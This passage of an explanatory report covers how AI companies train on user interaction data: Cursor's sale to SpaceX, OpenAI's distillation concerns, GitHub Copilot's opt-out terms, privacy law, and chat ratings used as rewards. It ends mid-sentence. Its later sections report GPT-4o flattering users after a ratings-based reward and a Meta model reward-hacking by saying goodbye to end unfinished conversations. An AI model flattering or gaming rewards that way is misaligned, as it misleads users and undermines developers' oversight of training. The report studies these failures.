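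Cursor's fundraising allows a rough estimate of how much SpaceX paid to be able to train Grok on Cursor's data. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that just before the April announcement, Cursor was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Financial investors could not have used the data to train Grok, so their valuation would have covered Cursor's customers, revenue and staff, plus whatever the data was worth to Cursor's own models. SpaceX paid less than $10 billion above that valuation, and the difference also bought control of the company and a new outlet for Grok. The comparison is loose because the $50 billion figure comes from talks, and investors may have been hoping for this kind of takeover.

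SpaceX also paid in shares, so $60 billion may overstate what it gave up. Barchart reports a share price of about $201 after SpaceX announced the deal. At that price, the purchase would take about 299 million shares. Morningstar's analyst note *SpaceX* called the stock significantly overvalued and put its fair value at $62, which would make those shares worth about $18.5 billion. A company that can pay with overvalued shares may accept a price it would refuse to pay in cash.

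Cursor's other assets were also useful to SpaceX. Morningstar expected the purchase to bring in staff quickly and speed up work on Grok. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the deal as one of Musk's efforts to catch up with rivals in coding tools. An established editor with paying customers clearly helps with that. Cursor's revenue was small next to the rest of SpaceX's AI business, which took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). At its earlier rate of $2.6 billion a year, Cursor would have contributed about $340 million between the closing and the end of September, or less than 5%.

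SpaceX could already use Cursor's data before the purchase, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the data justified the price. The purchase secured that access for the future and stopped a rival from buying Cursor, both of which could be worth a lot. The $10 billion in fees doesn't show what the data was worth either. SpaceX may have intended the larger fee as payment for Cursor's work on joint models, but would owe it only if the purchase fell through, so the fee also served as a penalty for walking away. The public figures suggest that the data was one reason for the deal but probably not the largest part of its price.

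### What Cursor's users had agreed to

Whether SpaceX may train on what a programmer did in Cursor depends mainly on a setting called Privacy Mode. In the June 2026 version of its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on customers' data while the setting is on. It also says that its agreements with model suppliers forbid the suppliers to store the data or train on it. The storage rule has exceptions. Suppliers may keep prompts that trigger an abuse detector, and some models fall outside the agreements. Cursor labels those models or asks an administrator to opt in.

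When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store codebase data, prompts, code snippets and "editor actions", and use them to train its models. These actions would include the acceptances, rejections and edits that Cursor turns into rewards. The overview does not give the share of users who turn Privacy Mode on. If businesses turn it on more often than hobbyists, Cursor's training data will contain relatively little professional work on large private codebases, where many of the design decisions that interested SpaceX are probably made.

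Cursor revised the overview in the month Grok 4.5 came out. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the versions of June 9 and July 15. Cursor had added SpaceXAI to the suppliers whose retention policies users should read. The new version no longer named Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks, which run models for Cursor, but still said that such companies might temporarily store inputs and outputs.

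By July, Cursor had also deleted two statements from the overview about sharing data with model suppliers. The June version said that with Privacy Mode off, prompts and limited telemetry (measurements of how people use the product) might go to a model's supplier when the user selected that model. A footnote exempted accounts created before October 15, 2025. Cursor may have stopped sharing this data, or only stopped describing the practice on that page. If the sharing continued, holders of older accounts lost a written promise that they were exempt. ConductAtlas rated the whole revision as low in severity.

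The revision did not change Cursor's permission to "train our models" on data from users who had Privacy Mode off. A user who read this before April 2026 would probably have taken "our models" to mean Tab and Composer. Once Cursor had trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, it could count Grok among its models under the same wording. Much of the Cursor data in Grok 4.5 presumably came from sessions before the two companies had any agreement.

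### Several claims on one suggestion

Cursor also needs more than the user's permission. Suppose a programmer at an insurance company has Privacy Mode off and asks an OpenAI model in Cursor for a function that calculates late-payment fees. The model reads the company's billing file and proposes ten lines of code. The programmer accepts them, then rewrites the line that rounds the fee. Cursor logs the billing file, the request, the ten lines, the acceptance and the edit.

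The insurance company normally owns the copyright in both the billing file and the rewritten line, because the programmer wrote the line at work. Cursor's terms allow training on both while Privacy Mode is off. But an employee who changes a setting may not have the authority to license the employer's code, so the company could argue that it never agreed to the training.

The programmer's edit is the most informative part of the record, but an employee who makes one has little control over how Cursor uses it. A freelancer might own the edited line until a contract transferred it to the client. Both the employee and the freelancer may have privacy rights if the log identifies them, but neither would normally receive anything when Cursor trains on the edit.

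OpenAI's claim comes from a contract. A clause against training competing models would stop Cursor from training a rival model on the ten lines, but it would not stop the insurance company from running the fee calculation in its billing system. OpenAI does not need to own copyright in the output to enforce the clause. However, a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so if the insurance company published its billing code and a stranger trained a model on it, OpenAI would have a much weaker case against the stranger than against Cursor.

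Cursor holds the log and has the user's permission to train on it, but that permission does not remove a restriction that Cursor accepted from OpenAI. SpaceX is in the same position because it bought the whole company, including its contracts, rather than only its records.

Suppose Cursor wants to train Grok on this record without using OpenAI's output. If it deletes the ten proposed lines, the acceptance is of little use because the record no longer shows what the programmer accepted. If it keeps only the finished function, nine of the ten lines still come from OpenAI's model. If it keeps only the rewritten line, it loses the comparison that made the edit informative. A month later, the programmer may ask a different model to work on the same billing file. The nine lines will then appear in the log as part of the company's codebase, and nothing in the text will show that they came from OpenAI's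 model.

It is also unclear whether a clause about outputs covers programmers' reactions to those outputs. Cursor could use the log to train a reward model that predicts which code programmers accept, then train Grok with it. Grok would not imitate code from OpenAI's model, but it would benefit from millions of judgments of that code. The answer depends on the wording of Cursor's contract with OpenAI, which was custom.

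OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, so Cursor's logs presumably contain a large amount of output from OpenAI's models. Cursor does not say in its announcement of Grok 4.5 whether it removed other companies' outputs from the trillions of tokens. OpenAI has not publicly said that Cursor failed to remove them.

### Why OpenAI decided to leave

Competing-model clauses are meant to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This can transfer some of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost of developing it. Companies also commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

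The clauses are hard to enforce because the supplier can see the prompts and the answers, but not what the customer does with the answers. An editor like Cursor can send a supplier millions of requests for code for legitimate reasons, so heavy use would not look suspicious. The supplier has to trust the customer, inspect its systems or agree on technical limits.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28, that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, which OpenAI described as similar to xAI's own. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

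OpenAI linked to an April 30 Forbes article as its source for the testimony, in which Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data to train its models. The admission strongly supports OpenAI's concern because it involves the same owner, the same family of models and the same kind of use that the clause forbids. However, admitting that xAI trained on the outputs is not quite admitting that this broke a contract, and the summary of the testimony comes from OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time.

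OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner. It did not accuse Cursor itself of misusing its models, and said it had "enormous respect" for Cursor's team and product. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited period after a change of control, so it had to decide soon after the closing. It proposed to stop supplying models on November 12, which gave developers 76 days, the longest notice the contract provided. Until then, it would not supply any new models.

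OpenAI may have had other motives. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* described the notice as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI also sells its own coding agent, Codex, so leaving Cursor would have taken popular models away from a competitor. But OpenAI would also have lost a large customer, so competition alone does not clearly explain the decision.

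Anthropic continued to offer its Claude models through Cursor. It had more at stake with SpaceX. Under contracts signed in May, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia processors, according to SpaceX. After the first three months, either company could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. The deal gave Anthropic a reason to avoid a quarrel, but that may not be why it stayed. The contracts also let Anthropic keep ownership of its content, models and related data, a much clearer arrangement than the one for the insurance company's ten lines.

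US officials have accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

### The deadline and the new agreement

When the November 12 deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it instead of cutting Cursor off, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had mentioned in August as a reason for caution.

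According to Constantin, OpenAI said that the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two companies had made the agreement possible. The announcement does not describe the protections. They could include labelling OpenAI's outputs in the logs and keeping them out of Grok's training data, but the billing file example suggests that this would be difficult once the outputs are part of customers' code.

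The original plan might not have kept OpenAI's outputs away from SpaceX. Constantin notes that after the cutoff, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys, which give paying customers direct access to a model. But Cursor's data-use overview says that requests made with a user's own key still pass through Cursor's servers, where Cursor assembles the final prompt. OpenAI would have ended its contract with Cursor while some OpenAI customers kept sending requests through a company SpaceX owned. A new contract with SpaceX at least gives OpenAI a direct claim if SpaceX misuses the outputs.

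The sale gave OpenAI a chance to negotiate because its contract had a change-of-control clause and Cursor's customers wanted OpenAI's models. Cursor's data-use overview gives programmers no comparable right. Programmers who object to the new owner can keep their later work out of training by turning on Privacy Mode or no longer using the editor, but the overview does not offer to remove their earlier work from models already trained on it.

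## GitHub Copilot's change of terms and what users agree to

On March 25, 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, announced that it would train AI models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant. The change took effect on April 24 and applies to users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. GitHub had previously stated clearly that it did not train on data from any plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). SpaceX bought a company to secure programmers' records, but GitHub already ran Copilot and needed only permission to use the data, which it got by changing a default setting.

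### The data and the opt-out

In GitHub's announcement, chief product officer Mario Rodriguez listed data the company may use. This includes the prompts and code that users send to Copilot, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository (a project's collection of files) and how users navigate it. It also includes the outputs users accept or modify, their use of features such as chat, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

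To opt out, a user disables "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" in the GitHub settings for Copilot. Users who had turned off an older setting that let GitHub collect data for product improvements stayed opted out. Opting out is free and removes no features. GitHub said that the list of products might grow, and Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* reports that the policy also covers the newer Max plan.

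It is unclear what happens to data collected before a user opts out. In its terms of service, GitHub promises that after the opt-out it will not "collect or use" the user's data for training "going forward". This could mean that GitHub excludes the older data from later training, or only that it adds no new data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* fits the second reading better, since there GitHub promises only to stop collecting data.

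The opt-out also covers only what users send to AI features and what they get back. It does not apply to a separate clause that lets GitHub and its affiliates train on content users post on the site. Rodriguez said that the new programme does not use content from issues or discussions, but the clause is broad enough to let GitHub train on public ones without changing its terms again.

### Business customers and private code

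GitHub does not train on data from Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise or repositories that enterprises own. Its Data Protection Agreement with business customers forbids such training without their authorisation. The contract with individuals is weaker, because GitHub can make a material change after 30 days' notice and treats continued use as agreement. The announcement came exactly 30 days before April 24.

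This exclusion depends on the user's plan and who owns the repository, not on how sensitive the code is. Suppose a freelancer with a Pro plan keeps a client's code in a private repository on a personal account. GitHub can train on the freelancer's sessions even if the client has never heard of the policy. Washington State University has tried to prevent this for its own code. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars staff from using personal Copilot plans with institutional code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval.

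GitHub also says that it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the files stored on its servers. But when a programmer works on those files with Copilot, the code that Copilot processes becomes interaction data. If a private repository has 400 files and Copilot reads 6 of them to answer a question, GitHub may train on what Copilot read from those 6, but not on the other 394. The promise protects less code as people give Copilot larger jobs. If the programmer then asks an agent to reorganise the project and it reads 300 files, most of the project becomes available for training.

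### Microsoft and outside model developers

GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, and they may train their own models on it. A user's opt-out also applies to these affiliates. GitHub says it will not share the data with outside model developers, and its terms rule out sharing for those developers' "own independent model training purposes". ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that GitHub may still hire service providers to help with training on its behalf, under contractual limits.

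Outside model developers can still receive Copilot users' code to answer those users' requests. For example, Copilot offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which GitHub noted in November 2026 requires data retention by default. Administrators of business plans must turn the model on before their staff can use it.

The choice of models also raises the problem OpenAI had with Cursor, because some of the outputs Copilot users accept come from other companies' models. Rodriguez did not say whether GitHub excludes these outputs from its training data.

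### GitHub's evidence that the data helps

GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-crafted code samples. In the year before the announcement, it added interaction data from Microsoft employees and saw what Rodriguez called "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages. He argued that data from outside users would help the models with a wider range of work.

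He did not give the size of the increase, name the languages or describe what GitHub compared. He also did not report how many suggestions each model made. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model improved, because an acceptance rate can rise while a model becomes less useful. Suppose an old model shows 1,000 suggestions and users accept 300, or 30%. A new model is identical except that it withholds 200 suggestions, of which users would have accepted 20. Users now accept 280 out of 800, or 35%, but they get less help. Cursor's account of its Tab model covered both the acceptance rate and the number of suggestions, so readers could check for this.

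Rodriguez also said that users' data would make Copilot's suggestions more secure and help it catch bugs. Acceptance rates are poor evidence of either improvement, because programmers accept insecure code when they don't notice the flaw.

Even a large gain from employees' data would not show how much other users' data would add. Students, hobbyists and small firms probably use languages and tools that few Microsoft employees use, which supports Rodriguez's argument, but they may also be less reliable judges of code. GitHub could test how much their data adds by comparing two models trained on equal amounts of data, one using only employees' sessions and the other a mixture, but it has published no such comparison.

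### How other companies' terms compare

Rodriguez defended the new default as consistent with "established industry practices", and other companies do much the same. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the tools that collect users' conversations to improve their responses. The table compares the terms for personal accounts and the treatment of business accounts. The entries for Claude and Gemini describe Anthropic's and Google's terms as of late 2025.

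| Product | Training on personal accounts | Business accounts | Retention | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user opts out | Off by default | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | A rating can send the whole chat to training, even after an opt-out |
| Claude | User chooses, with the switch preset to "on" | Off by default | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not | Anthropic stores the rated chat and may use feedback without payment |
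| Gemini | On for adults unless the user turns off activity history | Off without the customer's permission | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Google may act on feedback without any obligation to the user |
| GitHub Copilot | On unless the user opts out | Off without the customer's authorisation | Chats on github.com moving from 28 days to the life of the account | The opt-out covers ratings, but GitHub takes a perpetual licence over feedback on preview features |

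The defaults have some exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if the user has opted out on a personal account. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Opting out in ChatGPT also does not change the separate setting for training on the wider coding environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

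Ratings are a more important exception for human feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if an opted-out user gives a reply a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A user who dislikes the last answer in a 40-message conversation about a medical problem must therefore choose between reporting it and keeping the conversation out of training. People who know this rule will presumably rate fewer of their sensitive conversations, so OpenAI will learn less about those conversations from ratings.

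Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, seven months before GitHub's announcement. Before then, it had not trained on ordinary consumer chats. It asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose by October 8, 2025 whether to allow training, in an on-screen window where the training switch was already on. Users who agreed let Anthropic train on their new chats and any old ones they resumed, and keep their data for five years instead of 30 days.

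In August 2026, GitHub separately announced that it would merge Copilot Chat on its website and mobile app with its cloud agent, no earlier than September 28. It would then extend its retention of chat data to the life of the account. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, points out that a German company can easily write a 28-day limit into its deletion schedule, but not "the life of the account". Administrators who reject the merged product lose Copilot on the website and in the app.

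OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also makes exceptions to deletion for chats already separated from the user's identity and for legal obligations. The legal exception became important in 2025, when a US court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI told users that the order did not change its training policies.

### Why owning inputs and outputs is not enough

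GitHub says it does not claim ownership of users' inputs or outputs, and tells them, "They're yours." Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, users also keep their ownership rights in what they type. These statements do not rule out training, because the owner of a text can license it to someone else and still own it, as Copilot users do when they keep the default setting.

A user's reaction to a suggestion may also fall outside the statement about ownership. GitHub defines an input as content or context that someone provides to an AI feature, and an output as what the feature generates. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and deletes its third line a minute later, the programmer may own the code before and after the deletion, but the record of the deletion is not clearly an input or an output. GitHub has that record because it runs the service, and its promise not to claim ownership of the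 code does not give the programmer control of the record.

Companies often cover deliberate feedback with a separate licence. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in OpenAI's business terms that lets OpenAI exploit customers' feedback "without restriction or compensation". That permission is much broader than the one covering customers' prompts, which OpenAI does not train on by default. OpenAI's European consumer terms are narrower and let it use feedback without payment to provide and improve its services. ConductAtlas also quotes an Anthropic clause that explicitly counts rating an output as feedback.

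GitHub's feedback licence applies to people who test unfinished features. They give GitHub a permanent right to use their suggestions commercially, and GitHub may transfer that right or license it to others. The clause covers "any other feedback" that a tester chooses to give, which might include a thumbs-down but probably not the act of ignoring a Copilot suggestion. Implicit feedback can therefore fall outside both the ownership and feedback clauses, which leaves privacy law as its main protection.

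### Free use in return for data

Business customers sometimes get something in return for their data. OpenAI offers some organisations free tokens if they share their API traffic, which is the text their software sends to OpenAI's models and receives back, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Organisations in the most generous tier get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. OpenAI started the offer in December 2024 and planned to end it in April 2025, according to its *Good News! Extended*, but it was still adding new models to the offer in 2026.

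GPT-5, one of the eligible larger models, launched at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An organisation that used the full million tokens every day, four-fifths of them as input, would save $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. The offer costs OpenAI less, because its list prices presumably include a profit.

The free tokens are a weak guide to what human feedback is worth, because customers receive them for sharing prompts and outputs, and API traffic may contain no human reactions. Organisations can also choose which projects to share, so they will tend to share the ones they consider least valuable. Two other offers concern data closer to human feedback. OpenAI runs up to seven evaluations a week for free if a customer shares them, and it charges less to run a model that a customer has trained by reinforcement learning on shared data. Such data records what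 the customer considers a good answer, which is hard to learn from prompts alone. OpenAI does not publish the size of the discount.

Google's 2025 terms for developers outside Europe similarly allowed it to improve its products with data from the free tier of the Gemini API, but not from the paid tier. GitHub, however, doesn't compensate users of Copilot's individual plans for their data. Pro users pay the same price whether or not they share it.

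### Limits under European and US law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent, which must be an active choice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, and a training setting that is on by default isn't either, for the same reason. For users in the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies instead on legitimate interest. A company using this basis must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights and interests do not outweigh its own.

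In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interest could justify AI training in some cases, but told regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect. Copilot users who joined when GitHub ruled out training on their data could argue that they did not expect it. GitHub could answer that it gave them a month's notice and a working setting to turn it off.

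This defence is weaker for the use of other people's data. Cornelißen notes that Copilot chats contain error messages, code excerpts and occasionally customer data from test cases. A customer whose name appears in a test file has no Copilot account and never sees the setting. GitHub says it filters out sensitive data and removes identifying details where it can, which would help its case if the filters work well.

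GitHub's privacy statement (2026) lists rights of access, erasure and objection, which depend on where users live. An access request could show users which of their reactions GitHub has recorded. If they object to processing based on legitimate interest, the GDPR requires GitHub to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The statement also lists portability, the right to receive personal data in a machine-readable format and take it to another company.

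The right to data portability could weaken a company's exclusive hold on feedback, but it is narrower than the other rights. It covers only data that a person provided, and only where the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. GitHub needs prompts and code to perform its contract with the user, so a programmer could probably take these to a rival. EU regulators' guidance also counts logs of a person's activity as data the person provided, which might include accepted and rejected suggestions. The guidance excludes anything the company infers from that data, such as a predicted reward. If GitHub kept a user's reaction only for training, relying on legitimate interest, the right would not apply.

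In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. They cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, an educational products company that had promised not to share customers' data, then loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held.

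GitHub's change looks much safer on this test because GitHub announced it publicly, applied it to data from April 24 onward and preserved earlier opt-outs. Cursor removed a written promise to holders of older accounts. If it also changed how it treated their data, that would be closer to what the FTC staff described.

### Opt-out or opt-in

Companies have a reasonable argument for training on user data by default. Every user gets the better model, including those who opt out, and one more person's data barely changes it. If users had to opt in, they would gain almost nothing by doing so, and even those with no objection might not bother. Those who did opt in would probably be enthusiasts, whose habits differ from other users'.

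The default could have a very large effect. Suppose Copilot had 10 million individual users and only 5% of them ever changed a privacy setting. GitHub could train on data from 9.5 million people under opt-out but only 500,000 under opt-in, even though users' opinions about training would be the same in both cases.

Critics counter that if so few people change the setting, leaving it on is poor evidence that they agree. The privacy group noyb argued in 2025 that Meta should ask Europeans for consent before training on their posts. A court in Cologne disagreed that May. In a case brought by a consumer organisation, it refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train on adults' public posts. Training on prompts and private code would be harder to justify than training on posts that anyone can read. Cornelißen complains, more practically, that customers who do nothing get GitHub's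 later changes without having made a decision.

Critics can also point out that OpenAI and GitHub need a business customer's permission before they train on its content, and that OpenAI sometimes pays for it. A freelancer's code can be just as confidential as a corporation's, so businesses probably get this treatment more because of their bargaining power than because their content is more sensitive. The default also matters more for training than for most settings, because a user who discovers it late cannot remove their data from a finished model.

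Anthropic came close to a compromise in 2025 by showing every active user a window that asked for their choice, but the switch was preset to agree, which made agreeing easier than refusing. Without a preset, users would have to choose, and the company would learn how many agreed. GitHub could not learn this from its opt-out rate, because the rate does not distinguish users who never saw the setting from those who were happy to leave it on.

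## Ratings from chat users at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta have both used chat users' ratings as rewards in training, much as Cursor uses accepted and rejected code. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users. The company partly blamed a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. At Meta, a similar reward brought more positive reactions but made a chatbot less helpful and too quick to say goodbye.

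### Who rates answers and who does not

Chatbots usually show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under each answer, and some ask for details after a click. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes two other methods in ChatGPT. When a user regenerated an answer, ChatGPT asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. By 2024 it also sometimes showed two answers and asked which the user preferred, much as public voting sites do with answers from anonymous models.

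Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written a comment. More than half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so about half the times they used ChatGPT, or more often. These figures are probably far too high for users in general, because the researchers advertised on AI forums and asked other recruits beforehand whether they had submitted feedback. Reactions appear to be rare in logs from the Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users gave a Love reaction, a heart emoji, to about one message in 1,000. That reaction takes more effort than a thumbs-up, since the user has to press and hold the message first.

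People who give feedback also differ from those who don't. In the survey, daily users were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Among 78 respondents who had given no feedback in ChatGPT, about a third didn't know they could. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive.

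Suppose 900 out of 1,000 answers satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company receives 9 positive ratings and 5 negative ones. About 64% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the answers were satisfactory. The company can still use the ratings to compare two models if users respond at the same rates to both. But a model can raise its score without satisfying more users, by making satisfied users more likely to press thumbs-up.

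### Faults in the rating tools

The design of a rating tool also affects these response rates. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several from eBay. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. The researchers catalogued how the feedback tools in the other 32 worked, then asked 24 eBay employees to assess a selection of them and 13 eBay users to try a new design.

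Some feedback tools were hard to find because the icons appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it. Others differed between devices for no clear reason. Some products asked for both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on a phone, so a model could seem to get worse just because more people used it on their phones.

Clicks were also often ambiguous. Users disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a generated text applied to that text or to the whole feature. Some feedback forms offered reasons such as "Being lazy" or "overactive refusal" without explaining them, and the employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". When the researchers described a more serious problem, such as potentially harmful content, some users ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for a way to report it. A company that trains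 only on thumbs ratings may miss some of the worst failures.

Most of the products did not explain what would happen to the feedback. Any notice usually appeared only after the user had clicked an icon, and in some cases after the product had already sent the vote. Only two of the 13 users mentioned that the company might also collect data they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history. So few people would guess that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT can let OpenAI train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out of training.

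Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users in the study preferred to a five-star scale. They also recommend adding six to eight optional reasons in plain language, a text box and a few seconds to undo the feedback. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the paper to protect confidential information. The study also covered only free products in English. It is better evidence that these faults exist in leading products than of how common they are.

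### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model handled users' feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means trying to please users at their expense. As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

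Adding a second reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user wants to quit a job to sell a product that has no customers yet. A model could give an honest answer, suggesting that the user test demand first, or a flattering one, praising the user's courage. The scores below are invented, and each total is a weighted average of the two rewards.

| Answer | Primary reward | Ratings reward | Total with ratings at 20% | Total with ratings at 30% |
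|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The honest answer gets a higher primary reward in every column, but the flattering answer has the higher total once the weight on ratings passes 25%, even if neither reward changes. Reinforcement learning would then make flattering answers more common, because it trains the model to increase the total reward.

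The example also shows that two changes can look harmless separately but together make the flattering answer win. With ratings at 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.04. Suppose the model also remembers more about the user, which makes its flattery more personal and adds 0.05 to the flattering answer's total. The honest answer would still lead by 0.15 without the ratings reward, but with both changes it loses by 0.01.

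OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy either. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

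The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so the test relied partly on the same kind of data as the training. As with Cursor's accept rate, a better score could simply mean that the model had learned to win approval, in this case by flattery.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

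How much the ratings contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report training a version that differed only in the ratings reward. The episode shows that users can approve of a model with a serious fault, but not that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would have caused such a fault.

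### Love reactions at Meta

Meta ran a cleaner experiment than any in OpenAI's account. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight their training gave to Love reactions.

They chose Love reactions partly because these best predicted whether new users would stay. If a user's share of Love reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The equivalent figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. This may only mean that people who already like the chatbot react more and return more.

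The team then trained a smaller model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a Love reaction. Because these reactions are so rare, the team selected the million training examples so that 10% had one. During reinforcement learning, the team used this prediction as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety scores from reward models trained on expert annotators' judgments. The team weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions. Meta then tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

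| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These gains are small in absolute terms. The baseline model received about 1,000 Love reactions per million prompts, and the other two models received roughly 97 and 280 more. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is about 7 to 187 extra reactions, but the true interval is probably wider because one person can send many prompts. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

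The training mainly changed the model's personality. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The predictor learned this pattern, and the model earned a higher reward by ending conversations that the user had not finished. In one example, the version with the highest Love weight answered each of several gibberish messages with a goodbye. The predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and sometimes gave low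 scores to appropriate refusals.

### CharacterFlywheel

A second group at Meta decided not to use such predictions as direct rewards. The group uses a process called CharacterFlywheel to improve the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of which the group developed after the public launch in July 2024.

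The team trained models to predict five reactions to an answer: whether the user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes, give a Love reaction, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback. In most cases, they trained the predictor to minimise a standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes:

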